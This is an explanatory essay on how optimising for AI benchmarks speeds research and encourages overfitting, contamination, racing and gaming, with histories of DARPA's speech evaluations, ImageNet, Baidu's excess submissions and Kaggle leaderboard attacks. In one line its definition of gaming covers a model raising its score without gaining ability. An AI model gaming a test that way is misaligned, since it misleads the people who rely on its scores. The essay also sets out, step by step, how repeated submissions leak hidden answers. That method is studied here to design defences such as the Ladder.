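# How Optimising for Benchmarks Speeds Up AI and Encourages Racing and Gaming

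## How a shared metric can speed up work and distort it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) measure progress largely by scores on shared tests. One group publishes a set of tasks and a rule for marking them, and other groups run their systems on the tasks and compare scores. The first such tests appeared in the late 1950s, and the practice took hold in the late 1980s. Moritz Hardt, who studies it at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts every complaint in a long list against it but still credits the tests with driving the field forward. Hardt notes that company chiefs now cite their model's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, to shareholders.

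### One test, two teams

Suppose a foundation wants software that can read the total from a photograph of a shop receipt. It gives teams 10,000 photographs with the correct totals, to train their systems on, and another 1,000 whose totals it keeps secret. Each team runs its system on those 1,000 photographs and submits the readings, and the foundation's website ranks the teams by the share they got right. The tasks and the scoring rule together are a *benchmark*. The share of correct totals is the *metric*, the 1,000 receipts are the *test set*, and the ranking is the *leaderboard*.

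Two teams, Ash and Birch, both score 80 per cent. The foundation cannot decide which system to buy, so it photographs several thousand new receipts from the same shops. Ash's system reads 81 per cent of them correctly and Birch's reads 73 per cent.

The gap comes from how Birch developed its system. Over the year, Birch built some 200 versions and kept whichever scored best on the same 1,000 receipts. Its choices came to suit the creases and typefaces in those photographs, which is called *overfitting* to a test. Some of the receipts and their totals were also on a public web page that Birch included in its training data without noticing. Having test questions or answers in the training data is called *contamination*. If Birch's engineers had typed the answers in by hand, that would clearly have been *gaming*, which covers any action by a developer or a model that raises the score without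 improving the ability it is meant to measure.

*Racing* means speeding up or changing work to be ahead of rivals, while giving up some care, breadth or safety. A team can race without gaming the metric. Ash had planned a month of checks on faded and foreign receipts, but when it heard that Birch would submit on Friday, it dropped the checks and submitted an honest score on Thursday.

A simple sum keeps the parts of a score apart:

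score = ability + test-specific gain + luck

Ability is the share a system would get right, on average, on new tasks of the kind the test represents. Test-specific gain is the part of the score that does not carry over to such tasks. Luck comes mostly from which 1,000 receipts the foundation happened to pick.

| Percentage points | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 81 | 73 |
| Test-specific gain | 0 | 6 |
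| Luck | −1 | +1 |
| Score | 80 | 80 |

The leaderboard shows only the bottom row.

The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give a statistical version of the same idea. A benchmark yields an *empirical error*, the average error over its n test items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the system, xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its true total, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong reading and 0 for a right one. The buyer cares about the *expected error*, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over the whole population of receipts. The empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test items are independent of the system, are drawn independently from one population, and are numerous enough. Birch broke the first condition, so its score included test-specific gain. With too few items, luck can also affect the score. The single-population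 condition matters most when somebody rebuilds an old test with new questions. If the new receipts are harder to read, every system's score will fall, and the fall will look like evidence of test-specific gain even though the harder receipts caused it.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to receipts from these shops. Concluding from a high score that a system can "read documents" is a further inference, and Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that it needs its own support. They treat this as a question of construct validity, a term from psychological testing.

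People easily underrate how much luck affects a benchmark score. If a system would get 80 per cent right in the long run, chance typically moves its score by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction on a 1,000-item test, and by 4 on a 100-item test. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside for people who build benchmarks, recommends at least a few thousand items so that researchers can reliably detect a 1 per cent improvement. Pavão's chapter on judging machine-learning competitions discusses error bars and splitting a contest into phases as ways to reduce the role of chance.

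### Why a metric speeds work

Without the receipt benchmark, Ash and Birch would each report results on receipts they chose themselves, and a third team would have to rebuild both methods to compare them. Rebuilding is slow and often fails. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication effort in psychology in which 38 per cent of the shared code was unusable and only 31 per cent of the workflows reproduced. With a common test and working code, the comparison might take an afternoon.

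Quick comparison also gives researchers quick feedback. The statistician David Donoho's *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) attributes the pace of data-driven fields to shared data, shared code and challenge problems, which together draw researchers into "a tight loop of iterative experimental modification and improvement". A team takes last month's best entry, changes one piece, runs the test, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Shared code matters a good deal because it lets the runner-up start from the winner's work. Donoho calls a contest whose entrants mostly keep their code to themselves a proprietary-methods challenge. Much of the competition among AI companies is closer to that type. A company learns from a rival's high score that a result is possible, but not how to achieve it, so the gain in speed is probably smaller.

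A shared metric also helps funders judge research. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the modern benchmark format to DARPA, the American defence research agency. DARPA had funded translation and vision research that fell far short of its grand promises, and by the late 1980s it wanted a way to measure progress.

To get researchers to adopt a benchmark, Hendrycks and Woodside mostly recommend making it easier to use. They want one overall number instead of eight, software that people can run without much training, and a starting score low enough to leave visible room for improvement. They also observe that the most used benchmarks are the most likely to attract further use. Work therefore concentrates on a few tests, which makes comparison even easier and puts more pressure on each test.

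It is hard to establish how much benchmarks have sped up AI research. The mechanisms are plausible and the field has advanced, but we can't observe how it would have advanced without leaderboards. Hardt calls the success of benchmarks "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

### Why a metric distorts work

The best-known warning about targets comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target whichever measure of the money supply had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measure each country had chosen to target. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart offered a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed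 upon it ...". Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. The entry adds that the authority that sets a target often also wants to report success and may overlook manipulation to do so, a point that people who quote the law tend to leave out.

The best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, in which Strathern drew on Keith Hoskin's 1996 work on accountability.

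The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that he arguably got there first. Campbell's law, which dates from the 1970s, holds that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law therefore covers the work being measured as well as the measure, while Strathern's sentence concerns only the measure. In the Birch example, the 80 per cent misleads the buyer, and Birch has also spent a year on the creases in 1,000 photographs.

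Taken literally, Strathern's version is too strong for AI. Hardt reports that ImageNet, a photo-labelling benchmark, supported real improvements for nearly a decade under fierce competition, and that the ranking of models carried over to other datasets, though their absolute scores did not. In the sum above, if every team's score contains the same 5 points of test-specific gain, the scores are all too high but still rank the teams correctly. Manheim and Garrabrant are more careful than Strathern. They separate several mechanisms that go by Goodhart's name, and they say the trouble starts when people use a metric so heavily that further optimisation becomes "ineffective or harmful", which means that optimising for it can still be useful before then.

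An economic model explains why effort can drift towards what is measured even when everyone is honest, which none of these laws does. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer and a worker whose job has two parts, only one of which the employer can measure. One example is a teacher whose pupils are tested on basic skills but not on higher-order thinking. The employer pays a wage αx + β, where β is a fixed sum, x is measured performance (effort on the measured task plus random error) and α is the bonus rate. The model assumes that people will do some work for the fixed sum alone and will divide it between the tasks as the employer asks.

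Say an engineer at Ash willingly works 40 hours a week on salary. Some hours go into raising the benchmark score and the rest into kinds of receipt that the benchmark leaves out, and the week's value to Ash is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other. An even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. Now Ash adds a bonus for the score. An hour on either task is equally tiring, but only the benchmark work earns extra, so the engineer moves all 40 hours to it and may work 5 more. Hours on the measured task then rise from 20 to 45, but the week's value falls to 45 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this situation has no bonus.

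So stark a result depends on two assumptions: hours are perfectly interchangeable, and the job is worthless without its unmeasured part. In a milder case, where the worker goes on doing some of both, the best bonus (leaving out an adjustment for risk) is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of one more hour on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is the number of unmeasured hours that one extra measured hour displaces. If B₁ and B₂ are both 10, the best bonus is 5 when an extra measured hour displaces half an hour of unmeasured work, and zero when it displaces a full hour. The tasks may also help each other. If an extra measured hour instead adds half an hour of unmeasured work, the ratio is −0.5 and the best bonus rises to 15.

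Much of the disagreement over benchmarks is about whether that ratio is positive or negative. If trying to raise the receipt score leads Ash to build better image-cleaning software that helps with every kind of document, the pressure also improves work the test doesn't measure. The model fits AI research imperfectly because no single employer sets the bonus. Journals, investors and customers all reward the score, and none of them can reduce the reward for everybody. But any company with two teams can use the other remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom propose, which is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

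### Four ways for a score to rise

Nobody in the model breaks a rule, but Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating. Discussions of benchmarks often fail to distinguish such conduct from much milder behaviour. Birch's system, with its true ability of 73 per cent, can illustrate the difference.

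Birch might make an honest improvement by training on receipts from many more kinds of shop. Ability then goes from 73 to 78, and the score rises by about as much on both old and new receipts.

Birch might also keep the best of 200 versions, as it did. If all 200 were equally able and made unrelated errors, the best would still score nearly 4 points above the average by chance. That gain counts as test-specific because it will vanish on new receipts. This is unintended overfitting, a by-product of ordinary tuning. Real versions of a system resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower. The histories of ImageNet and the Kaggle contests give a better idea of its size.

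The same arithmetic applies to selective reporting. Birch finishes five equally able systems, tests them all, and publishes only the best result, which on average will be about 1.6 points above the typical one. The published result is accurate, but a reader would need to know about the other four to subtract the 1.6 points.

Cheating means knowingly breaking the rules of the test, for instance by training on the answers, but people disagree about what the rules forbid. Campbell described a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to specific items on it, and defended this by saying that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test. Campbell wrote that most people thought teaching the answers was scandalous, but that there was still disagreement about whether contractors should be allowed to coach pupils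 on similar items from other tests.

Deliberate and accidental training on test answers can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A model may have "crammed better for the test", in Hardt's phrase, because an engineer added the answers to its training data or because a web crawl picked them up. Its score would drop by the same amount on fresh questions either way, so evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as internal messages, training records or an admission.

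The claims that benchmarks speed up AI, encourage gaming and encourage racing each need their own evidence, beyond a steep rise in leaderboard scores. Showing that a metric sped up a field requires an estimate of how fast the field would have moved without it. Researchers can look for gaming by testing models on fresh questions, checking training data and reading logs of what a model did during a test. Evidence of racing comes from company decisions, such as bringing a release forward or skipping a check, together with some sign that a rival was the reason.

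## Speech recognition under DARPA: one error rate for everyone

Histories of AI benchmarks usually give a central place to the speech recognition programme that DARPA set up in the mid-1980s. The agency wanted a strict test because American funders had stopped trusting speech and translation researchers.

John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the first transistor, did much to end that trust. In 1966 he chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed machine translation for the National Academy of Sciences. The committee found that translation software was not very good and advised the government to spend "hardheadedly toward important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals". According to the linguist Mark Liberman in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (2015), funders read between the lines, and American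 funding for machine translation went to zero for more than 20 years.

Pierce was much ruder about speech recognition. In a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, he compared its attraction for investors to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline", and wrote that most people in the field behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He also had a serious complaint about method, which was that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment". In his account, a typical researcher built an elaborate system, it failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from the failure.

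DARPA tried speech again anyway in 1971, when it asked five groups to build demonstration systems for a simple recognition task and left almost everything else up to them. One of the resulting systems, *Harpy*, used a brute-force approach that failed with a larger vocabulary, according to *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition*. Liberman reports that DARPA ended the project after three years and that there was no American research funding for speech recognition or translation from 1975 to 1986. He must mean public funding, because IBM continued its research. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013) recounts how Fred Jelinek's team there laid the foundations of modern speech recognition in the 1970s.

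### The common task method

Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, designed a programme to withstand Pierce's criticisms. Liberman calls the design the common task method. DARPA first worked with the researchers to define the task in detail and plan the evaluation, and published both before anything else. The National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, wrote the scoring software and gave it to everyone. Teams received transcribed recordings for training their systems and another set, the development test, for checking their progress. The recordings for each official evaluation stayed hidden until it took place. When the results came out, every team had to explain its method to DARPA and the other teams.

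Accounts differ on whether the idea was Wayne's. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI research that draws on 45 interviews, traces it to a 1985 proposal by another DARPA manager, Allen Sears, and credits Wayne with organising the first competition in 1987. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) gives much of the credit to Jelinek at IBM.

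Few people liked the regular tests at first. Sceptics still said that recognising speech was as impossible as turning water into gasoline, whatever anyone measured. Researchers complained that the tests were "like being in first grade again".

### Word error rate

The programme's metric had to be one that a computer could calculate without a human judge. For speech, the standard choice is *word error rate* (WER). A program lines up the system's transcript with a correct one, called the reference, and finds the smallest number of word changes that would turn one into the other. Each change is a substitution (a wrong word), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word):

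WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

TIMIT, a speech dataset that DARPA paid for, includes the sentence "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year." Suppose a system hears "She had your dark suit in the greasy watch water year." The first six words match, and the rest line up like this:

| Reference | – | greasy | wash | water | all | year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
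| System | the | greasy | watch | water | – | year |
| Error | insertion | | substitution | | deletion | |

The reference has 11 words, so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 11, or about 27 per cent. A system that adds enough extra words can score above 100 per cent.

The error rate counts every word the same, so dropping "not" from a doctor's dictated note is one error, just like dropping "the". Koch and Peterson write that people acknowledged at the time how crude such a measure was. But any two laboratories that ran the software on the same transcripts would get the same number, which Pierce's mad inventors had never been able to offer.

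### How the score sped up the work

The most direct effect was on funding. DARPA could resume paying for speech research because the test made exaggeration hard, and it could continue because its managers could see error rates fall. The computational linguist Kenneth Church argues in *Emerging trends* (2017) that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

The automatic score also let researchers quickly make a change, test it and repeat, a process they call *hill-climbing*. Liberman recalls that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. Most of the gains were tiny, and he describes a 1 per cent improvement as a reason to open the champagne. But small gains compound. If each one removes 1 per cent of the remaining errors, about 70 of them cut the error rate in half. Without a quick and exact score, a team could hardly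 tell which of its changes had produced such small gains.

Hourly testing encourages overfitting, as happened to Birch in the receipt example. A team could tune its system to the development test as closely as it liked, but the official evaluation used hidden recordings, so gains that did not carry over to them would not improve the team's official score.

Open comparison settled a years-long argument over whether speech recognition should use hand-written rules or statistics. The 1987 competition had two entrants. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules, and the research company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from transcribed recordings how likely one sound is to follow another and how each sound tends to appear in the audio. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that theory-minded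 linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN's system won narrowly. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical approach won by a wide margin.

Results can be very misleading when every laboratory uses its own data, as an example from the 1960s shows. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes a set of 1,800 handwritten letters and digits that two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected from 50 people. One published method for reading such characters had a reported accuracy of 78.4 per cent. When Highleyman and Kamentsky rebuilt it and tested it on their own set, its accuracy was 19.6 per cent.

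Laboratories also joined DARPA's evaluations without being paid to. They got data they could not easily have collected themselves and a full account of how the best systems worked. Liberman wrote in an abstract for the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) that the method had begun as protection against fraud, but its most important effects might be lower barriers to entry and faster communication between scientists.

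The disclosure rule probably also limited racing. Koch and Peterson describe a contest whose winner would get the grant, which gave entrants a strong reason to be first. But the winner had to explain its method as soon as the results were out, so a lead was worth less than it would be to a company that can keep its methods secret.

The practice spread well beyond speech. Liberman compared two conferences on language processing and found that none of the 34 presentations at the 1983 conference used a published dataset or a formal metric, while all 274 at the 2010 conference used published data and published evaluation methods.

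### What happened to the error rates

DARPA kept changing the task, so no single curve of error rates covers the whole programme. The early Resource Management task had a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Later tasks included requests for air travel information, then broadcast news and Switchboard, a collection of spontaneous telephone conversations. *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) lists Switchboard among the hardest, since people on the telephone hesitate, break off words and correct themselves. Error rates rose again with every move to harder speech, even as the systems improved.

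Liberman's rule of thumb is that the error rate on a given task falls by a fixed percentage each year until it levels off at a floor, which depends on the task and the quality of the data. At 10 per cent a year, for example, an error rate of 40 per cent would fall to 14 per cent in a decade. Progress could also stop for a while, as it did around 2000, when Switchboard error rates stayed between 20 and 30 per cent. Several companies had since reported rates within the range at which human transcribers disagree with each other, according to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019). Church and Hestness did not conclude that the machines were as good as people, because when two people disagree about a word it is often a matter of opinion, while computers make mistakes that no person would.

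Good scores did not always help the sponsors. Church and Hestness report that Jack Godfrey, one of the creators of Switchboard, saw a large gap between how systems did in the evaluations and how they did on the tasks that government and industry cared about. They call it Godfrey's gap. Overfitting may explain part of it, but a system can also do badly because the sponsor's recordings differ from the test's. Some tests covered a narrow range of speakers. TIMIT's 630 speakers, for example, were mostly employees of Texas Instruments. According to *Datasets*, a textbook chapter on the data behind machine learning, 70 per cent of them were men and 92 per cent were white. Even an accurately measured error rate on those voices was a poor guide to how a system would handle a caller with a foreign accent.

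Thirty years after the common task method began, Liberman's overall verdict was that it had mostly avoided the "glamour and deceit" Pierce complained of.

### How much of the speed came from the test

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, David Donoho credits the pace of data-driven fields to shared data, shared code and challenge problems. He argues that progress speeds up most when all three are available with almost no effort, so that a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it. He thinks progress is notably slower in fields that lack one of the three. Much computational science shares data and code but has no common challenge, while medical researchers often cannot share patient records.

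Donoho even argues that the particular technology hardly matters. He writes that if neural networks had not taken off in 2012, some other method could have produced many of the same advances, given the same investment. He points out that challenges had already brought computers using older methods from poor to human-level performance at recognising faces, fingerprints and voices.

DARPA's speech programme was an early version of what Donoho describes, with shared data and a challenge. It was slower because teams had to explain their methods but did not have to hand over working code.

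The claim is hard to verify because much else was changing at the same time. According to AAAI, whose magazine published Liberman and Wayne's history of the field, the research teams also used ever larger language datasets and rapidly increasing computing power. Donoho himself estimates that the world's computing capacity is perhaps 10,000 times what it was when the smartphone era began. Liberman lists the growth of digital text and better machine learning among the reasons for success. He thinks the cultural change was "probably more important" than either, but he offers no measurement of their separate effects.

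The hidden Markov model had been around since the 1960s, and Koch and Peterson attribute its low reputation partly to weak computers and a shortage of digital data. IBM was developing statistical recognition long before Wayne's first competition. The programme therefore did not invent the winning method, and faster computers might have made it succeed anyway. But the competitions provided public evidence for it, which probably persuaded other laboratories to switch sooner.

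DARPA had no control group. The closest comparison is its own project of the 1970s, which had money and able teams but no common test of this kind, and which failed. Even that comparison is weak, because the computers of 1987 were so much faster. Much of the testimony also comes from people who were involved. Wayne ran the programme, and Church helped lead the return to data-driven methods that it encouraged.

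The case that the test helped is strongest for funding, which resumed after a gap of about 11 years. It is reasonable to think the test also produced more progress per dollar, but nobody has shown how much more.

### Did the 1987 results start an AI winter?

An "AI winter" is a period when interest and funding collapse. Church describes Wayne as the person who ended one in speech and language research. John Pavlus gives almost the opposite account in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He writes that the 1987 benchmark showed state-of-the-art AI could not beat "dumb" statistical approaches, and that this poor performance helped bring on an AI winter in which funding dried up for 25 years.

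The article links to Koch and Peterson at this point, but their chronology doesn't support its claim. They blame the AI winter on the failure of *expert systems*, programs that reasoned from rules specialists wrote by hand. Companies had promised these systems would handle problems as hard as medical diagnosis. By 1984, leading researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky were warning the public about their limits. In Koch and Peterson's account, the collapse came first and gave DARPA the opportunity to try benchmarks.

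Pavlus has a point about systems built from hand-written rules. The 1987 and 1988 results were bad news for the people who built them, and may well have sped up the decline of such systems. But the "dumb" approach that beat them was an early form of machine learning, and Koch and Peterson describe the next two decades as very productive for it. The evidence from speech research fits a revival much better than a winter.

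### Fewer methods and fewer datasets

Church was pleased that data-driven research had won a place in his field, but he later became uneasy about its dominance. "Now there is no longer much room for anything else," he wrote in a passage that Church and Hestness reprint. They worry that the research literature is turning into a "giant leaderboard", where a paper needs good numbers but not much insight.

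Koch and Peterson argue more broadly that when a result counts as important only if it beats the best score so far, the safest career choice is to make a small improvement to the leading method. A researcher with a very different idea may need years to make it competitive, and will have little to publish in the meantime. They call the outcome a *monoculture*, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which can be very productive but reduces variety.

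To test this, they searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for terms connected with five approaches to AI. The number of papers on deep learning, which uses large neural networks, rose sharply in 2013, after such a network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. The number on the other approaches stayed roughly flat while the field grew quickly, so their share shrank.

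Benchmarks had been spreading for 25 years by the time the field narrowed, and several families of methods competed on them through the 1990s and 2000s. Koch and Peterson offer two reasons for that variety. Data and computing power were still scarce, so no approach could pull far ahead. Journals and theorists also cared about things other than accuracy. For instance, papers often plotted a "learning curve", which favoured methods that needed few examples. Deep learning then improved reliably with more data and computing power, which the other methods could not use as well. In *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their work, Koch and Peterson attribute the narrowing to a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning, which seems fairer than saying that benchmarks narrowed the field by themselves.

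Whether the narrowing did any harm depends on how good the neglected methods were. If deep learning was simply better, researchers were right to drop the rest. Donoho is much keener on competitive challenges than the critics are, but he supports their case by citing work suggesting that a design that was easier to explain and needed far less computation could have matched the neural network that won in 2012. If he is right, the field may have passed over good alternatives because the neural network happened to enter the contest first.

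Bernard Koch also worked on a study of the tests themselves. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, used Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and the datasets they use. They took 133 research tasks, such as face recognition, with 26,691 papers between them, and measured how unevenly the papers on each task were spread over the available datasets. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

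G = [n / (n − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of datasets, xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset. The first factor corrects for small samples. The coefficient is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. A task with five datasets, used 58, 20, 11, 6 and 5 times, has a coefficient of 0.60.

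That was also the median across the study's tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Researchers were still creating new datasets, but others used them less. Across the whole catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

These figures cover only datasets, so they do not show that methods narrowed too. Koch and colleagues also accept that some concentration is healthy, because a test is useful for comparison only when many people use it. Concentration grew most slowly in language processing, one of the first fields to adopt DARPA's method, and whether it grew there at all depended on the statistical model.

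## ImageNet and Kaggle: what repeated use of one test did

Most computer vision researchers in the 2010s competed on the same test, ImageNet, and reused its photographs for almost a decade. Researchers later rebuilt ImageNet with new photographs, and compared scores from 120 contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They found far less overfitting than theory allows. In theory, the researchers who reused ImageNet's photographs should have overfitted to them badly, as Birch did to its receipts.

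### The contest and its 2012 result

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which online workers sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest on part of it. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest in detail. Teams trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, whereas PASCAL VOC, the older contest it was modelled on, had only about 20,000 photographs in 20 categories. Teams then ran their systems on separate test photographs and uploaded the results to a server for marking. After the first year the organisers never released the correct answers.

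The usual metric was *top-5 error*. A system names five categories for each photograph and makes an error if the correct one is not among them. Russakovsky and colleagues give the results up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives some later ones:

| Year | Winning team or system | Top-5 error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2 |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8 |
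| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6 |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3 |

The 2012 winners, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, entered a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers, trained on graphics processors. The runner-up used hand-designed image features and had an error rate of 26.2 per cent. The network's lead of almost 10 points was convincing, because the winning score had improved by only 2.4 points the year before. In 2013 the vast majority of entrants used the same kind of network. The contest drew 24 teams that year, more than the first three contests combined.

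As with speech recognition in 1988, a public win persuaded a whole field to adopt a method that already existed. *Academic competitions* (2023), a review of such contests, describes ImageNet as a catalyst and test bed for neural networks, but does not credit it with the ideas behind them. It is hard to say how much the test itself contributed, because the organisers also supplied over a million labelled training photographs, and a network as large as AlexNet could hardly have done without them. A big public dataset with no leaderboard might have had much of the same effect, though probably more slowly, since each laboratory would have had to be persuaded separately.

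By 2017 the test had reached saturation, and the organisers ended the classification contest.

### Baidu's 200 submissions

The test server also accepted submissions between contests, so companies could claim a record at any time of year. On 6 February 2015 Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent, just below the 5.1 per cent that researchers had measured for a person. Google reported 4.82 per cent five days later. In May the Chinese search company Baidu reported 4.58 per cent. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) credited this result to a custom-built supercomputer, many altered copies of the training photographs, and higher-resolution images. The final system averaged the output of six networks.

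The server's web page allowed two submissions a week. ImageNet's organisers (2015) found that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit for those 24 weeks was about 48. In one five-day stretch in March, the team made more than 40.

The organisers gave two reasons why this mattered. A team with many submissions can pick whichever of several nearly identical systems scores highest by chance. It can also use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further, though it should use only the training and validation data for that. The organisers told Baidu that its results were not comparable with other teams' and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months.

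Baidu first called the extra submissions an "honest mistake", as Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. It then held an internal review, concluded that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and dismissed the leader. VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules* identified the leader as Ren Wu, *Deep Image*'s lead author.

In AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), Wu denies cheating and argues that the limit applied to each person, so the paper's five authors could have made about 260 submissions. Wu admits to two bursts of more than ten submissions in a week and calls them a mistake. The rule's wording was loose enough for Wu's reading, but that reading would justify only five accounts, and the organisers counted 30.

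Baidu's error rate had fallen from 5.98 to 4.58 per cent over these months. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra submissions contributed, but a rough one is possible. The test had 100,000 photographs, so chance typically moves an error rate near 5 per cent by about 0.07 points. If Baidu had submitted 200 equally able systems with unrelated errors, the best would have beaten the average by about 0.19 points, compared with about 0.15 for the best of the 48 permitted submissions. Picking the luckiest system therefore explains very little of the 1.4-point improvement. But Baidu led Google by only 0.24 points, so even a small advantage cast doubt on the record. Steering the research by test scores may have helped more, but outsiders can't estimate how much.

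The case looks like racing as well as gaming, because three companies passed one another by fractions of a point within about three months. But there is no public record of why the team exceeded the limit, and Wu and Baidu disagree about whether anyone meant to break a rule.

### How scores leak the answers

Organisers limit submissions because every score reveals a little about the hidden answers. An extreme example shows how much the scores can reveal. An entrant faces a test of 10,000 yes/no questions and knows nothing about any of them.

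1. The entrant submits 1,000 lists of random answers. Each scores about 50 per cent, typically half a point above or below.
2. Whenever a list scores below 50 per cent, the entrant flips every answer in it. A list that scored 49.6 per cent now scores 50.4. After the flips, the 1,000 lists average about 50.4 per cent.
3. For each question, the entrant takes the majority vote of the 1,000 lists.

On a typical question, about 504 of the 1,000 lists now give the right answer, compared with 500 from blind guessing. The count varies by about 16 from question to question, so the 4 extra votes put the right answer in the majority about 60 per cent of the time. The entrant's final list therefore scores about 60 per cent on this test, but it would score 50 per cent on new questions.

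For k random lists and n questions, with k well below n, the score is roughly

score ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

If the entrant had resubmitted the luckiest of the 1,000 lists, it would have scored only about 51.6 per cent. Most of the harm comes from combining information from many scores. This kind of leak is called *adaptive overfitting*, because entrants can adapt each new submission to earlier scores.

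In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) simulated a similar attack that throws away the low-scoring lists instead of flipping them. Their contest had 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the leaderboard. The attacker's score climbed steadily on those 4,000 and stayed at chance on the other 8,000.

Kaggle contests work in much the same way. Kaggle randomly splits the test questions into a public part and a private part without telling entrants which is which. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains that during the contest, the public leaderboard ranks entrants by their best score on the public part. Scores on the private part determine the final ranking.

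Some entrants have chased the public score anyway. Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard in a contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, which drew nearly 2,000 participants. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had "played" the leaderboard, partly automating the adjustments that raised its public score. It finished eighth as a result, because only the private score counted. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) raises the possibility that a team would also inflate its public score to discourage rivals from making a final submission.

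### Blum and Hardt's Ladder

A private test set protects the final ranking but leaves the public one open to inflation. Blum and Hardt designed a rule called the Ladder to protect the public one too, by publishing a new score only when it clearly beats the team's previous best. If Rₜ is the error rate on the leaderboard after submission t, R̂(fₜ) is the measured error of the new system, and η is a margin that the organiser chooses:

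- if R̂(fₜ) < Rₜ₋₁ − η, the leaderboard shows R̂(fₜ), rounded to the nearest multiple of η;
- otherwise it goes on showing Rₜ₋₁.

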